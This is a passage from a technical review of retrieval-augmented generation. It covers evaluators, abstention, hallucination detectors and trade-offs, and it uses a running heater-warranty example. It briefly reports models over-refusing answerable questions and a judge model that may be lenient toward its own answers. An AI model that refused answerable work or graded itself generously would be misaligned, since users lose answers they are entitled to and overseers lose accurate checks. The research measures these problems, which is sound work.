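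Chen and colleagues built their own evaluator, RINSE, from three components. One tests whether the passages cover every part of the question. Another tests whether any passage contains something that looks like an answer. The third uses the internal state of a small Qwen model that has read the best passages together. RINSE adds the three scores after putting them on a common scale:

$$s(q,E)=\sum_r\frac{h_r(q,E)-\hat c_r(|E|)-\hat\mu_r}{\hat\sigma_r}$$

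Here *h<sub>r</sub>* is the raw score of component *r* for question *q* and passages *E*. The term *ĉ<sub>r</sub>* corrects for the number of passages, because raw scores tend to rise as passages are added. The last two terms are the mean and standard deviation of the corrected scores in the training data.

| Method | Average over six collections | SQuAD 2.0 | Real search results |
|---|---|---|---|
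| RINSE | 0.837 | 0.684 | 0.813 |
| Joren and colleagues' prompt, with GPT-6 Luna | 0.784 | 0.799 | 0.800 |
| UPR, a reranking method | 0.721 | 0.699 | 0.661 |
| Corrective RAG's evaluator | 0.632 | 0.626 | Not reported |
| Joren and colleagues' prompt, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen | 0.540 | 0.539 | Not reported |

GPT-6 Luna outputs only 0 or 1, so it often gives both texts in a pair the same label. It tied on 26–57% of pairs, depending on the collection. A rater that tied on 40% of pairs and got all the others right would score only 0.80, because each tie counts as half. GPT-6 Luna's 0.784 therefore does not mean that it has become a worse rater since it scored 93%.

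The last column is the more realistic test. It uses 3,149 questions for which only one of two retrievers, BM25 or an embedding model, had found all the supporting passages. RINSE and GPT-6 Luna scored about the same on this test. GPT-6 Luna was clearly better on SQuAD 2.0, the collection with the most near misses like the heater example, so a small evaluator cannot yet fully replace a large one.

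RINSE takes a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor. Despite its good ranking, it was not a strong filter. When Chen and colleagues placed it in front of their 12 models, the models answered 51.1% of the questions with insufficient text, down from 63.6%, but they also answered fewer of the questions with sufficient text (78.3%, down from 86.1%).

### Reading the model's hidden state

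The commit-abstain study found that a model's internal activity before its first word carries information about whether it should answer. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to read that information directly.

To stop models from answering from memory, they first took 2,391 questions from three public collections and had Gemini 2.5 Pro replace the answers in the documents with invented ones. If a document gave a singer's birthplace as Leeds, for example, the altered version might give Porto, and every other document that mentioned Leeds would change too. A model could then find the expected answer only in the supplied text.

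Each question came with three sets of five documents, one for each label.

| Label | Documents supplied |
|---|---|
| Answer | The gold document and four distractors |
| Refuse | Five distractors |
| Conflict | The gold document, a copy with a different answer, and three distractors |

The classifier works in three steps:

1. The model reads the documents and the question but does not write anything.
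2. Software records the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, in one layer. This is a list of numbers that represents what the model has computed so far.
3. Logistic regression turns those numbers into a probability for each label.

For a hidden state *h*, the probability of label *y* is

$$P(y\mid h)=\frac{e^{w_y\cdot h+b_y}}{\sum_c e^{w_c\cdot h+b_c}}$$

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* for each label, and the sum runs over all three labels. If the exponents for the heater question were 1.2 for "answer", 2.0 for "refuse" and −0.5 for "conflict", the probabilities would be 29%, 65% and 5%, so the system would decline.

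Huq and colleagues trained a classifier on each layer of 16 models and kept the layer that did best on separate validation questions. The best layer was near the middle for most models. They compared the classifiers with prompts that told the models to refuse or report a conflict when appropriate. The false-answer rate is the share of "refuse" and "conflict" cases that the classifier labelled "answer".

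| Model | Accuracy, best prompt | Accuracy, classifier | False-answer rate, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1-Tiny-90M | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

Across all 16 models, accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 and the false-answer rate from 0.06 to 0.14. Some of the largest gains over prompting are less impressive than they look. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, is a base model not trained to follow instructions, so a prompt about refusing was unlikely to work. For gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model, the best prompt matched the classifier.

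The dataset is also easier to control than a real document store. BM25 picked the distractors from the other questions' documents, and many of them are probably less like the question than heater A's manual. So the classifier may have partly learned to detect whether any document is on the right subject. Huq and colleagues describe the dataset as a diagnostic test, not a replacement for realistic evaluation.

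Accuracy also fell when the question came before the documents in the prompt. With 20 documents instead of five, accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.84 to 0.72 after retraining and to 0.68 without it. Like the commit-abstain test, the method needs access to a model's internal computation.

Huq and colleagues tested four of the classifiers on RAGTruth questions that came from real web searches. The test covered only two of the three labels because RAGTruth does not label conflicting documents. Accuracy was 0.84 to 0.92, but macro-F1, which weights each label equally however rare it is, was only 0.63 to 0.65. The classifiers therefore did much worse on one of the two labels, probably the rarer one.

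Results from another system show that a controlled test can be a very poor guide to performance on other data. In *SURE-RAG*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained a checker that compares a drafted answer with the retrieved passages. On their controlled test, it had a macro-F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o. On HaluBench, a separate collection of hallucinated and sound answers, its F1 score for finding the unsafe answers was 0.33, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o.

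### Combining sufficiency with confidence

A selective answering system scores each question and answers only those that score above a threshold. The developer can adjust the threshold to answer more questions or make fewer errors, whereas a yes-or-no gate has only one setting. The share of questions answered is called coverage.

Joren and colleagues combined FLAMe's sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its own answer. For commercial models, they asked for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. For open models, they sampled 20 answers and repeatedly asked the model whether each was correct. The model therefore has to draft an answer first, although the system can still withhold it from the user. A logistic regression then estimates the chance of a hallucination:

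$$P(\text{hallucination})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_sS+w_cC)}}$$

*S* is 1 if the text is sufficient and 0 if not, *C* is the model's confidence, and training sets the weights. Both weights should normally be negative, since sufficient text and high confidence make an error less likely.

The invented figures below show how the two signals work together on 100 questions.

| Retrieved text | Model's confidence | Questions | Correct if answered |
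|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | High | 40 | 36 |
| Sufficient | Low | 20 | 14 |
| Insufficient | High | 20 | 9 |
| Insufficient | Low | 20 | 2 |

The developer can then choose which groups to answer.

| Questions the system answers | Coverage | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 61 | 39 | 61% |
| All except insufficient text with low confidence | 80% | 59 | 21 | 74% |
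| Those with high confidence | 60% | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| Those with sufficient text | 60% | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| Those with sufficient text and high confidence | 40% | 36 | 4 | 90% |

Declining to answer the 20 weakest questions prevents 18 wrong answers and loses only 2 correct ones. Declining to answer the other 20 with insufficient text prevents 11 more wrong answers but loses 9 more correct ones.

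Using the sufficiency label together with the model's confidence, rather than confidence alone, raised accuracy by more than 10 points for Gemma 2 27B on HotPotQA when the model answered only the questions it was most likely to get right. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, also on HotPotQA, the gain was over 5 points when it answered about 70% of the questions. For Gemma on Musique there was no gain, and the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero. Gemma was right on only 18.4% of those questions, so its confidence already predicted most of the errors. All the models in these tests date from 2024.

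A newer test shows a similar trade-off. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) reports coverage (the share of questions answered) and error rates for four small models as the threshold for answering rises. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.30 lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's coverage from 85.1% to 69.6%. Its wrong answers fell from about 26% of all questions to 14%, while its correct answers fell only from 59% to 56%.

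### The correct answers that a strict gate discards

The main objection to abstaining whenever the context is insufficient is that models often answer correctly anyway. In Joren and colleagues' larger collections, they did so on 35–62% of such questions. On Musique, GPT-4o correctly answered 83.4% of the questions with sufficient context and 61.4% of those without it, which made up more than half the collection. Overall, it answered about 71% of the questions correctly. If it had abstained on all the questions with insufficient context, and only those, that share would have fallen to 37%.

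Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring, with 1 point for a correct answer and a penalty of *L* for a wrong one, the gate pays off when

$$L>\frac{\text{correct answers lost}}{\text{wrong answers prevented}}$$

The results on the 52 hand-labelled pairs with insufficient context give these break-even penalties:

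| Model | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers prevented | Gate pays off if *L* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 21 | 0.24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 19 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 8 | 1.5 |

For Gemini and Claude, the gate is worthwhile even if a wrong answer does much less harm than a correct one does good. For GPT-4o, it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least one and a half times as much harm as a correct one does good. A real rater also rejects some texts that are sufficient, which raises the required ratio of harm to good for all three models.

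A general assistant that answers questions about well-known facts should usually not abstain just because the retrieved text is not enough. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that answered 83.7% of such questions correctly without any documents. When given three true but off-topic passages and told to answer only from them, the model abstained in all 147 runs. For example, it could name the San Francisco 49ers from memory as the American football player Kaepernick's team, but declined to answer when the passages were off-topic. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) describes a system that, instead of abstaining, predicts whether retrieval will improve the answer and uses the model's memory if not. In nearly all configurations, this gave better answers than always using the retrieved text.

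A RAG-only system has good reason to accept losing some correct answers when its documents are private, when users need to check the source, or when a person can take over the question. Those answers are worth less in these cases than on a public benchmark. At the heater shop, a correct answer would mostly be luck. If the system declines, the customer has to phone the manufacturer, but if it answers "24 months", the customer may find out in month 18 that the repair isn't free.

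## Can a check after answering catch the error?

A developer can still test the finished answer and withhold it if the retrieved text doesn't support its claims. Whether this check catches an answer copied from the wrong document depends on how it splits and tests those claims.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

RAGAS, a toolkit for testing RAG systems, calls its version of this test "faithfulness". *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (2026) describes the steps:

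1. A language model reads the question and the answer, and splits the answer into short statements.
2. For each statement, the model decides whether the retrieved text supports it.
3. Software divides the number of supported statements by the number of all statements.

For a set of statements *S* and retrieved text *c*, the score is

$$\text{groundedness}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}v(s,c)$$

where *v* is 1 if the text supports the statement and 0 if it does not.

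Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, work through an answer about the rules of a free trial.

| Claim in the answer | Evidence in the retrieved text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Only new users are eligible | Contradicted |
| Verification is not required | Users must verify their identity first | Contradicted |
| The trial lasts 14 days | The trial lasts 14 days | Supported |
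| Verified new users can get one 7-day extension | Three separate sentences, taken together | Supported |
| The trial includes priority email support | None | Unsupported |

The text supports two of the five claims, so the answer scores 0.4.

Yu and colleagues' detector, RT4CHART, flags the whole answer if any claim fails, rather than averaging across claims. Suppose a customer asked only about heater B's warranty, and the reply made four supported statements about cleaning the filter and one wrong statement about the warranty. Its average would still be 0.8.

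RT4CHART also checks each claim against the retrieved text twice, first in overlapping windows of 25 sentences and then as a whole. The second check can find support that no single window contains, as with the claim about the extension.

### Why "24 months" can score 1.0

In the heater example, the model replies "The warranty runs for 24 months", and the retrieved chunk contains the same sentence. The answer has one claim and the chunk supports it, so the score is 1 ÷ 1 = 1.0.

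To catch the mistake reliably, the checker needs the product's name in both the claim and the chunk.

| Claim that the checker tests | Chunk without its heading | Chunk headed "Heater A" |
|---|---|---|
| "The warranty runs for 24 months." | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "The warranty on heater B runs for 24 months." | 0 from a strict checker, 1.0 from a lenient one | 0 from a strict checker |

If the heading is restored, a strict checker looks for evidence about heater B, finds only evidence about heater A, and rejects the claim. Restoring the heading helps little if the claim no longer names the product.

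This can happen when software splits the answer into claims. RT4CHART's splitter receives only the answer, so if the answer doesn't mention heater B, the claim won't either. The model that later judges the claim also receives the question and may detect the mismatch. RAGAS gives its splitter the question, so the splitter can produce a full claim, but the prompt doesn't require it to. Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue in *Mycelium* that splitting is part of the detector because it determines which claims are checked and how many the score is divided by.

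The score can also penalize an honest abstention, which is the reply the shop should want. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, RAGAS counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. That reply about heater B could therefore score 0 while the wrong answer scores 1.0. The study applied RAGAS to 20 hand-labelled responses, and all scored below 1, including five that the author judged free of unsupported claims. The sample is small, but the problem follows from how RAGAS defines support. A developer can avoid it by identifying abstentions first and leaving them out of the average.

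A model can also raise its score by saying less. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) found that the ranking of models reversed when answers also had to cover the relevant facts. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared several ways of repairing 916 flagged answers. Deleting the flagged claims reduced measured hallucination the most, but rewriting them kept more of the content.

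### Testing relevance as well

A groundedness check alone misses some answers taken from the wrong source, so developers often also test whether the retrieved text fits the question (context relevance) and whether the reply does (answer relevance).

RAGAS measures answer relevance by having a language model write several questions that the answer would fit, then using an embedding model to compare them with the real question. From "The warranty runs for 24 months", the language model might write "How long does the warranty run?", which is very close to what the customer asked, so the wrong answer would pass. As *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025) points out, an answer can be highly relevant and still contain unsupported claims.

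Answer relevance is better at catching replies that change the subject, such as advice about the filter. It should also catch "Heater A's warranty runs for 24 months", which is grounded and true but doesn't answer the question. The RAGAS method might miss this reply, because asking about heater A instead of heater B changes only one letter of the question.

Context relevance is more useful here if the standard is strict. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) requires the retrieved text to focus on the question and contain enough information for a complete and accurate answer. This is close to Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context. A looser test that only checks whether the text is on the same topic would pass heater A's warranty.

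| Test on the "24 months" answer | Heading missing | Heading restored |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness, with heater B named in the claim | Depends on the checker | Should fail |
| Answer relevance | Passes | Passes |
| Context relevance, judged by topic | Passes | Probably passes |
| Context relevance, judged by sufficiency | Depends on the checker | Should fail |

Toolkits also use these names differently. *LLM-Assisted Question-Answering on Technical Documents Using Structured Data-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes DeepEval's "contextual relevancy" as how well the answer and the retrieved text match in topic. One answer in the paper scored 1 for both faithfulness and answer relevancy but only 0.59 for contextual relevancy. That difference would give a developer a reason to look at the retrieved text, though it doesn't prove the answer was wrong.

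Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIN*, tested whether a sufficiency check before answering and a groundedness check afterwards catch different errors. They used LongMemEval, a set of questions about a user's past conversations, with GPT-5.4-mini as the checker. Their published rates imply these shares of all questions:

| Checks in use | Answered | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
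| None | 100% | 62% | 38% |
| Sufficiency before answering | 79% | 57% | 22% |
| Groundedness after answering | 80% | 55% | 25% |
| Both | 64% | 51% | 13% |

Adding the groundedness check to the sufficiency check prevented about 8 more wrong answers per 100 questions, but also blocked about 6 correct ones. So the two checks catch partly different errors, but the groundedness check is worth adding only if a wrong answer does nearly as much harm as a correct one does good, or more.

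### The main kinds of detector

**Entailment models** can test each sentence of the answer against the retrieved text, and they are usually small enough to run on every reply. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) compares several detectors on the same sentences from RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers in which people marked the hallucinated words. A plain entailment model had an AUROC of 0.721. MiniCheck, a model trained to check facts, had an AUROC of 0.831 when given the full retrieved text.

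**Language-model judges** receive the retrieved text, the question and the answer, with instructions for finding unsupported claims. The 14-billion-parameter judge in Bouke's test scored 0.853, slightly better than MiniCheck, but used about 28 times as much computation per sentence. Extra training can make a much smaller judge competitive. Parchiev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on labelled examples, which raised its AUROC on RAGTruth's question-answering task from 0.761 to 0.935. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.888 without such training.

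**Classifiers that mark unsupported words** read the retrieved text and the answer in one pass and estimate, for each token of the answer, whether the text supports it. LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth, is a well-known example. A reviewer can see which words the classifier marked, but not which evidence contradicts them.

**Internal-signal methods** look at a model's activity while it processes the answer. ReDeEP measures how much attention certain attention heads pay to the retrieved text and how much the MLP layers change the model's predictions. It treats low attention and large changes as signs that the model is relying on memory. This is the wrong signal for the heater problem because a model that copies "24 months" from the chunk pays close attention to the retrieved text, so its answer should look faithful.

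Detectors that read a model's activity can use a different model from the one that wrote the answer. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) passes the source, question and answer through a small open model and reads that model's activity.

**Citation checks** test whether the passage cited for each claim supports it. When an answer has no citation, Bouke's own method can suggest a passage. It measures a sentence's probability with all the retrieved text, then again with each passage removed in turn. The passage whose removal lowers the probability most is the likely source. Three people judged that this passage fully supported 58% of 120 grounded sentences and at least partly supported 82.5%.

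Bouke also tests groundedness by measuring how much an answer's probability drops when all the retrieved text is removed. As with ReDeEP, the heater answer would probably pass, because "24 months" is much more likely with the chunk than without it. The probability of a correct answer from memory would drop less, so the test could flag it. Bouke acknowledges that the method does not flag a sentence faithfully grounded in a wrong passage.

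The table below gives a strong recent result for each kind of detector. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of errors that the detector flags. "False alarms" is the share of flags that are wrong.

| Kind of detector | Computation | Recent result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model or fact checker | Low | AUROC 0.831, MiniCheck on RAGTruth sentences | 11%, Vectara's HHEM on relabelled RAGTruth |
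| Language-model judge | High if the judge is large or tests each claim | AUROC 0.935, trained Qwen on RAGTruth questions | 22%, RT4CHART on relabelled RAGTruth |
| Classifier that marks words | Low | F1 0.681, LettuceDetect on relabelled RAGTruth | 9%, same test |
| Internal signals | One pass through an open model | AUROC 0.880, a trained classifier on RAGTruth questions | 55%, ReDeEP on RAGTruth questions |
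| Citation check | One judgement per citation | 82.5% of suggested passages at least partly supported a grounded sentence | Not reported |

The rows use different measures and versions of the data, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. A detector with a low false-alarm rate can also miss many errors. LettuceDetect missed 45% of the hallucinated answers in the relabelled RAGTruth, compared with 8% for RT4CHART.

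### What RAGTruth scores measure

RAGTruth covers question answering, summaries, and short texts written from structured data about businesses. Its answers come from older models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) lists RAGTruth's four labels: evident conflict with the retrieved text, subtle conflict with it, evident unsupported addition, and subtle unsupported addition. None of these labels is specifically for an accurate sentence from the wrong document.

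The original labels also missed many errors. When annotators relabelled 408 of the examples, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then reviewed the full test set, using a language model to find doubtful labels and two people to settle them. They found 1.68 times as many hallucinated answers as the original labels showed. A detector that correctly flagged one of the missed errors would have lost points under the original labels.

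Mixing the three tasks can make a detector look better than it is. ReDeEP's published AUROC for Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth was between 0.73 and 0.75. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested a rule that flagged all the texts written from structured data, and only those. The rule scored 0.71, because 86% of those texts contained a hallucination, compared with 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries.

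Within each task, ReDeEP scored 0.40 on structured data, 0.64 on questions and 0.58 on summaries. It scored 0.50, the level of chance, when Dubanowska and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 answers from another collection, using settings chosen on RAGTruth. The newer internal-signal classifiers in Parchiev and colleagues' test did much better within each task, but they were trained on RAGTruth data.

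Artificial errors can be even more misleading. In the HaluEval benchmark, a language model wrote the wrong answers on purpose. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a trained detector had an F1 of 0.97 on HaluEval's questions with the source text and 0.96 without it. The detector barely needed the source to identify the wrong answers, so its score is poor evidence that it would detect a mismatch between heater A and heater B.

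Real errors are harder to catch. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRIVIA+, a collection of 3,224 naturally written answers, some with very long source texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was the best judge the researchers tried, with an F1 of 0.694. It caught 82% of the hallucinated answers, but 40% of its flags were wrong. Its F1 fell from 0.712 on source texts under 1,000 characters to 0.621 on those over 5,000. Individual human annotators were only about 77% accurate after training, so the researchers combined several people's labels.

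SelfCheckGPT samples several answers and treats disagreement among them as a sign of hallucination. Its results depend heavily on the test setup. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that it caught over 90% of the errors in RAGTruth's question answers, but that nearly 80% of its flags were wrong. On the relabelled RAGTruth, Yu and colleagues found that it caught only 17% of the errors and made no false alarms. The two teams used different versions of the method, numbers of samples, thresholds and labels. SelfCheckGPT might not help the heater shop in either version, because answers copied from the same chunk would agree.

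### Tests with the wrong source

Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025) provide the most relevant categories in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*. Their benchmark, based on ByteDance's customer-service data, includes 1,000 cases for testing hallucination, of which 321 concern the misuse of retrieved results and 144 what they call "relevance hallucination". Their judge's verdicts matched people's on 82.6% of labelled examples, but that figure covers all kinds of hallucination together.

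Parchiev and colleagues tested detectors on answers to SQuAD 2.0 questions. Their trained Qwen judge had an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.846 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.784 for the best classifier based on internal signals. Each score combines answerable and unanswerable questions.

None of these comparisons includes a detection rate for answers drawn from irrelevant or wrong-source passages. A developer can measure this by taking correct question-and-answer pairs about heater A, changing the product in the question to heater B, and leaving the chunk and answer as they are. A good checker should accept the original pairs and reject the altered ones. The test should include chunks with and without their headings.

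### False alarms on a consumer-complaints chatbot

A detector's precision usually falls when errors are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of wrong answers and flags 10% of correct ones. If 400 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it raises 360 correct flags and 60 false alarms. If only 50 are wrong, it raises 45 correct flags and 95 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its flags are mistaken. Many benchmarks contain a far higher share of errors than a good live system produces.

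Conversation adds another source of false alarms. Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025), in *HalluDetect*, studied a chatbot that helps consumers in India with complaints. They collected 115 conversations between the chatbot and legal experts, averaging about seven turns each. Their detector works in three stages:

1. It retrieves twice as many documents as the chatbot did, summarizes the earlier conversation, and has a language model list possible hallucinations.
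2. A second prompt rates each one's severity from 1 to 5 and discards those below 4.
3. Software collects the rest, with the suspect sentence and the reason for each flag.

In one conversation, the list included unsupported phone numbers for a consumer commission and the phrase "Feel free to ask". The phone numbers received a severity of 5 and stayed on the list. The polite phrase received a 1, so the detector discarded it.

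| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluDetect with GPT-4o mini | 54.3% | 94.3% | 0.689 |
| HalluDetect with Llama 3.1 8B | 54.6% | 80.6% | 0.651 |
| LettuceDetect | 30.6% | 96.9% | 0.465 |
| HHEM 2.1 | 27.9% | 98.4% | 0.435 |

On the relabelled RAGTruth, 91% of LettuceDetect's flags were right, but it missed almost half of the errors. On the chatbot, it caught nearly every error but also flagged polite remarks and follow-up questions. A developer can't rely on a detector's published false-alarm rate to hold for a different kind of text.

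HalluDetect improved precision considerably, but almost half of its flags were still wrong. In one case, it flagged an email address the user had supplied earlier in the conversation. It used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the chatbot. Its reported recall may be too high, because the annotators worked from its flags and could have overlooked errors it missed. It also treats the retrieved documents as true, so an accurate quotation from the wrong document could go unflagged unless the extra retrieval revealed the mistake.

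Missing records can also cause false alarms. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) checked 8,680 factual claims made by human support staff. The company's knowledge base and the records available to its AI agent fully supported only 74.8% of them. About half of the unresolved claims concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete. A strict groundedness check would flag such claims even when the staff member was right.

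### Checkers that share the model's blind spots

A model that checks the answer may accept the same related but off-topic passage that misled the answering model. For example, if both models receive a warranty sentence without its heading, the sentence can't be matched to the heater it covers.

Judges may also be lenient toward their own answers. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered questions using reference material that covered only some parts of each question. Two Claude models then checked the answers to the covered parts for unsupported claims.

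| Model that answered | Added claims found by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Added claims found by Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% of covered parts | 56% of covered parts |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% of covered parts | 41% of covered parts |

Haiku found fewer added claims than Sonnet did in both Haiku's and Llama's answers, so most of the difference is probably because Haiku is a more lenient judge in general. The gap was larger for Haiku's own answers, which could be due to self-preference or a difference in how Haiku and Llama write. Haiku's overall accuracy was 10 percentage points higher than Llama's when Haiku was the judge, but about equal when Sonnet was.

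HalluDetect's results fit the same pattern. The detector caught 81% of the chatbot's errors when both used Llama 3.1 8B, and 94% when the detector used GPT-4o mini instead. GPT-4o mini may simply be a better judge, so the gap doesn't prove that Llama has trouble detecting its own errors.

Using judges from different companies may help. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, judges from three model families agreed on which repair method removed the most hallucinations, but their individual judgements often differed. A second judge could therefore catch some errors that the first misses, but it couldn't recover a product name that is missing from its input.

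A check that compares the product in the manual's record with the one on the customer's order would still catch the "24 months" answer. It wouldn't work if the customer describes the heater without naming it and has no order on file.

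## Do stricter prompts, training or repeated searching cure the problem?

A developer can try to reduce a model's wrong answers by telling it to refuse when the retrieved text lacks the answer, training it on such cases, or letting it search again. All three work in some tests, but none is reliable when the text is closely related to the question without answering it.

### Instructions to refuse

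An instruction to refuse works best on questions far from anything in the document store. In a small test, published on a personal blog as *The 0% RAG result failed the harder test*, Chiu (2026) counted a model's hallucinations with and without such an instruction.

| Unanswerable questions | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 far outside the store | 4 | 0 |
| 100 near misses from SQuAD 2.0 | 78 | 48 |

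Each near-miss question came with a passage that was on the right subject but lacked the answer. The instruction prevented 30 hallucinations, but the model still hallucinated on almost half of these questions. The perfect score on the first set is weak evidence, because a model with a true error rate of 20% would answer ten questions without an error about one time in nine.

Chiu also added a reranker, which raised answer accuracy from 70% to 81%. With the instruction in place, hallucinations on the near misses rose from 48 to 52, which could easily be due to chance.

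*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* reports a much better result for three other small models. The models received five highly ranked search results that lacked the answer and were told to abstain if the context was not enough. They answered at most 1% of the questions. The difference from Chiu's 48% probably comes mostly from the questions, because the near misses in SQuAD 2.0 are deliberate, while the passages in the other test only had to match the question well enough for a search to return them. The reply format, which required an explicit choice between "answer" and "abstain", may also have helped.

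The same models did far worse when one of the five passages supported a wrong answer, answering 41.6% of the questions with the instruction and 58.2% without it. Telling them to reason about the context before deciding lowered the rate only to 37.8%. Such a passage can count as sufficient context, so checking for missing information doesn't detect it.

When all five passages supported the right answer, the instruction also reduced the share of questions the models answered, from 91.7% to 79.3%. A little under half of the answers they withheld would have been correct.

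Many small models don't follow such instructions at all. Huq and colleagues tried four prompts on 16 models in their three-way test, where guessing scores 0.33. Ten never scored above 0.36. Smaller models, and those not trained to follow instructions, tended to answer every question, while larger ones often refused too much. Averaged over the four prompts, OLMo-3.1-32B recognized 97% of the cases with insufficient text but only 41% of the cases it should have answered.

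Huq and colleagues conclude that prompts alone can't fix either fault. That conclusion is too strong for the models that can follow prompts, because the wording changed their scores a lot. Qwen3-4B scored 0.59 with one prompt and 0.80 with another, and gpt-oss-20b ranged from 0.61 to 0.82.

### When over-refusal outweighs the benefit

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of several prompts in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. They gave six models a search tool and asked them answerable questions along with similar unanswerable ones, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. The figures are averages over the six models.

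| Change to the prompt | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| State that abstention is a valid response | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Give examples of abstention | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| Have the model first judge whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% |

The examples raised abstention by 13.2 points and cost 1.8 points of accuracy. This looks like a good exchange, but it depends on how many questions are unanswerable. If they make up a share *u* of all questions, the examples prevent 13.2*u* wrong answers per 100 questions and lose 1.8(1 − *u*) correct ones. The two are equal when

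$$u=\frac{1.8}{13.2+1.8}=0.12$$

If fewer than 12% of a support desk's questions are unanswerable, the examples prevent more correct answers than wrong ones. They are then worth adding only if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good. The same calculation applies to another model and document store, but a developer would have to measure the rates again.

### Training on distractors

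A developer with access to a model's weights can train it on the passages most likely to mislead it. Amiraz and colleagues did this with two small Llama models, using 800 questions from Natural Questions. Each training example had a question, its correct answer and five passages. Half of the examples included one relevant passage and the four most distracting ones the researchers had found, while the other half included only distractors.

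For comparison, they also trained the models in the ordinary way, on the top five passages from a retriever or a reranker. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B on other questions from Natural Questions.

| Training passages | Correct, no relevant passage | Correct, relevant passage present | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 12.8% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| From the retriever | 21.0% | 62.4% | 46.9% |
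| From the reranker | 19.9% | 63.2% | 47.0% |
| Hard distractors | 32.0% | 59.8% | 49.4% |

Distractor training more than doubled accuracy when no passage was relevant. When one was, accuracy was about 3 points lower than with ordinary training.

The model must have recalled or guessed the answers counted in the 32.0%, because none of the passages contained them. The gain was largest on TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, where accuracy without a relevant passage rose from 39.8% to 68.9%. This supports the explanation that the model learned to ignore the passages and use its memory, since a language model has probably learned many of these facts.

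That may be useful in a general assistant, but it may not be allowed in a RAG-only system. The score gives no credit for declining to answer, and half of the training examples taught the model to give a definite answer when none of its passages supported one. A model trained this way might copy from heater A's manual less often, but it would probably guess a period instead.

### Training to abstain

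Joren and colleagues tried to teach a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to reply "I don't know". They trained it on 2,000 questions with retrieved text and replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" in 400 of them. In one version they chose the 400 at random, and in another they chose only questions with insufficient context. These are the results on Musique:

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
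|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Correct answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
| "I don't know" for 400 random questions | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% |
| "I don't know" for 400 questions with insufficient context | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

The paper's introduction says that this training can raise abstention at the cost of correct answers. That is true only compared with training on correct answers alone, where abstention was zero. After this training, the model abstained about 10 points less often than the original model and gave wrong answers about 15 points more often. The pattern was the same on HotPotQA.

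The method may have reduced abstention, because the researchers compared versions of the model from two points in training and kept the one with the most correct answers, which favors a version that abstains less. Results also varied greatly between versions.

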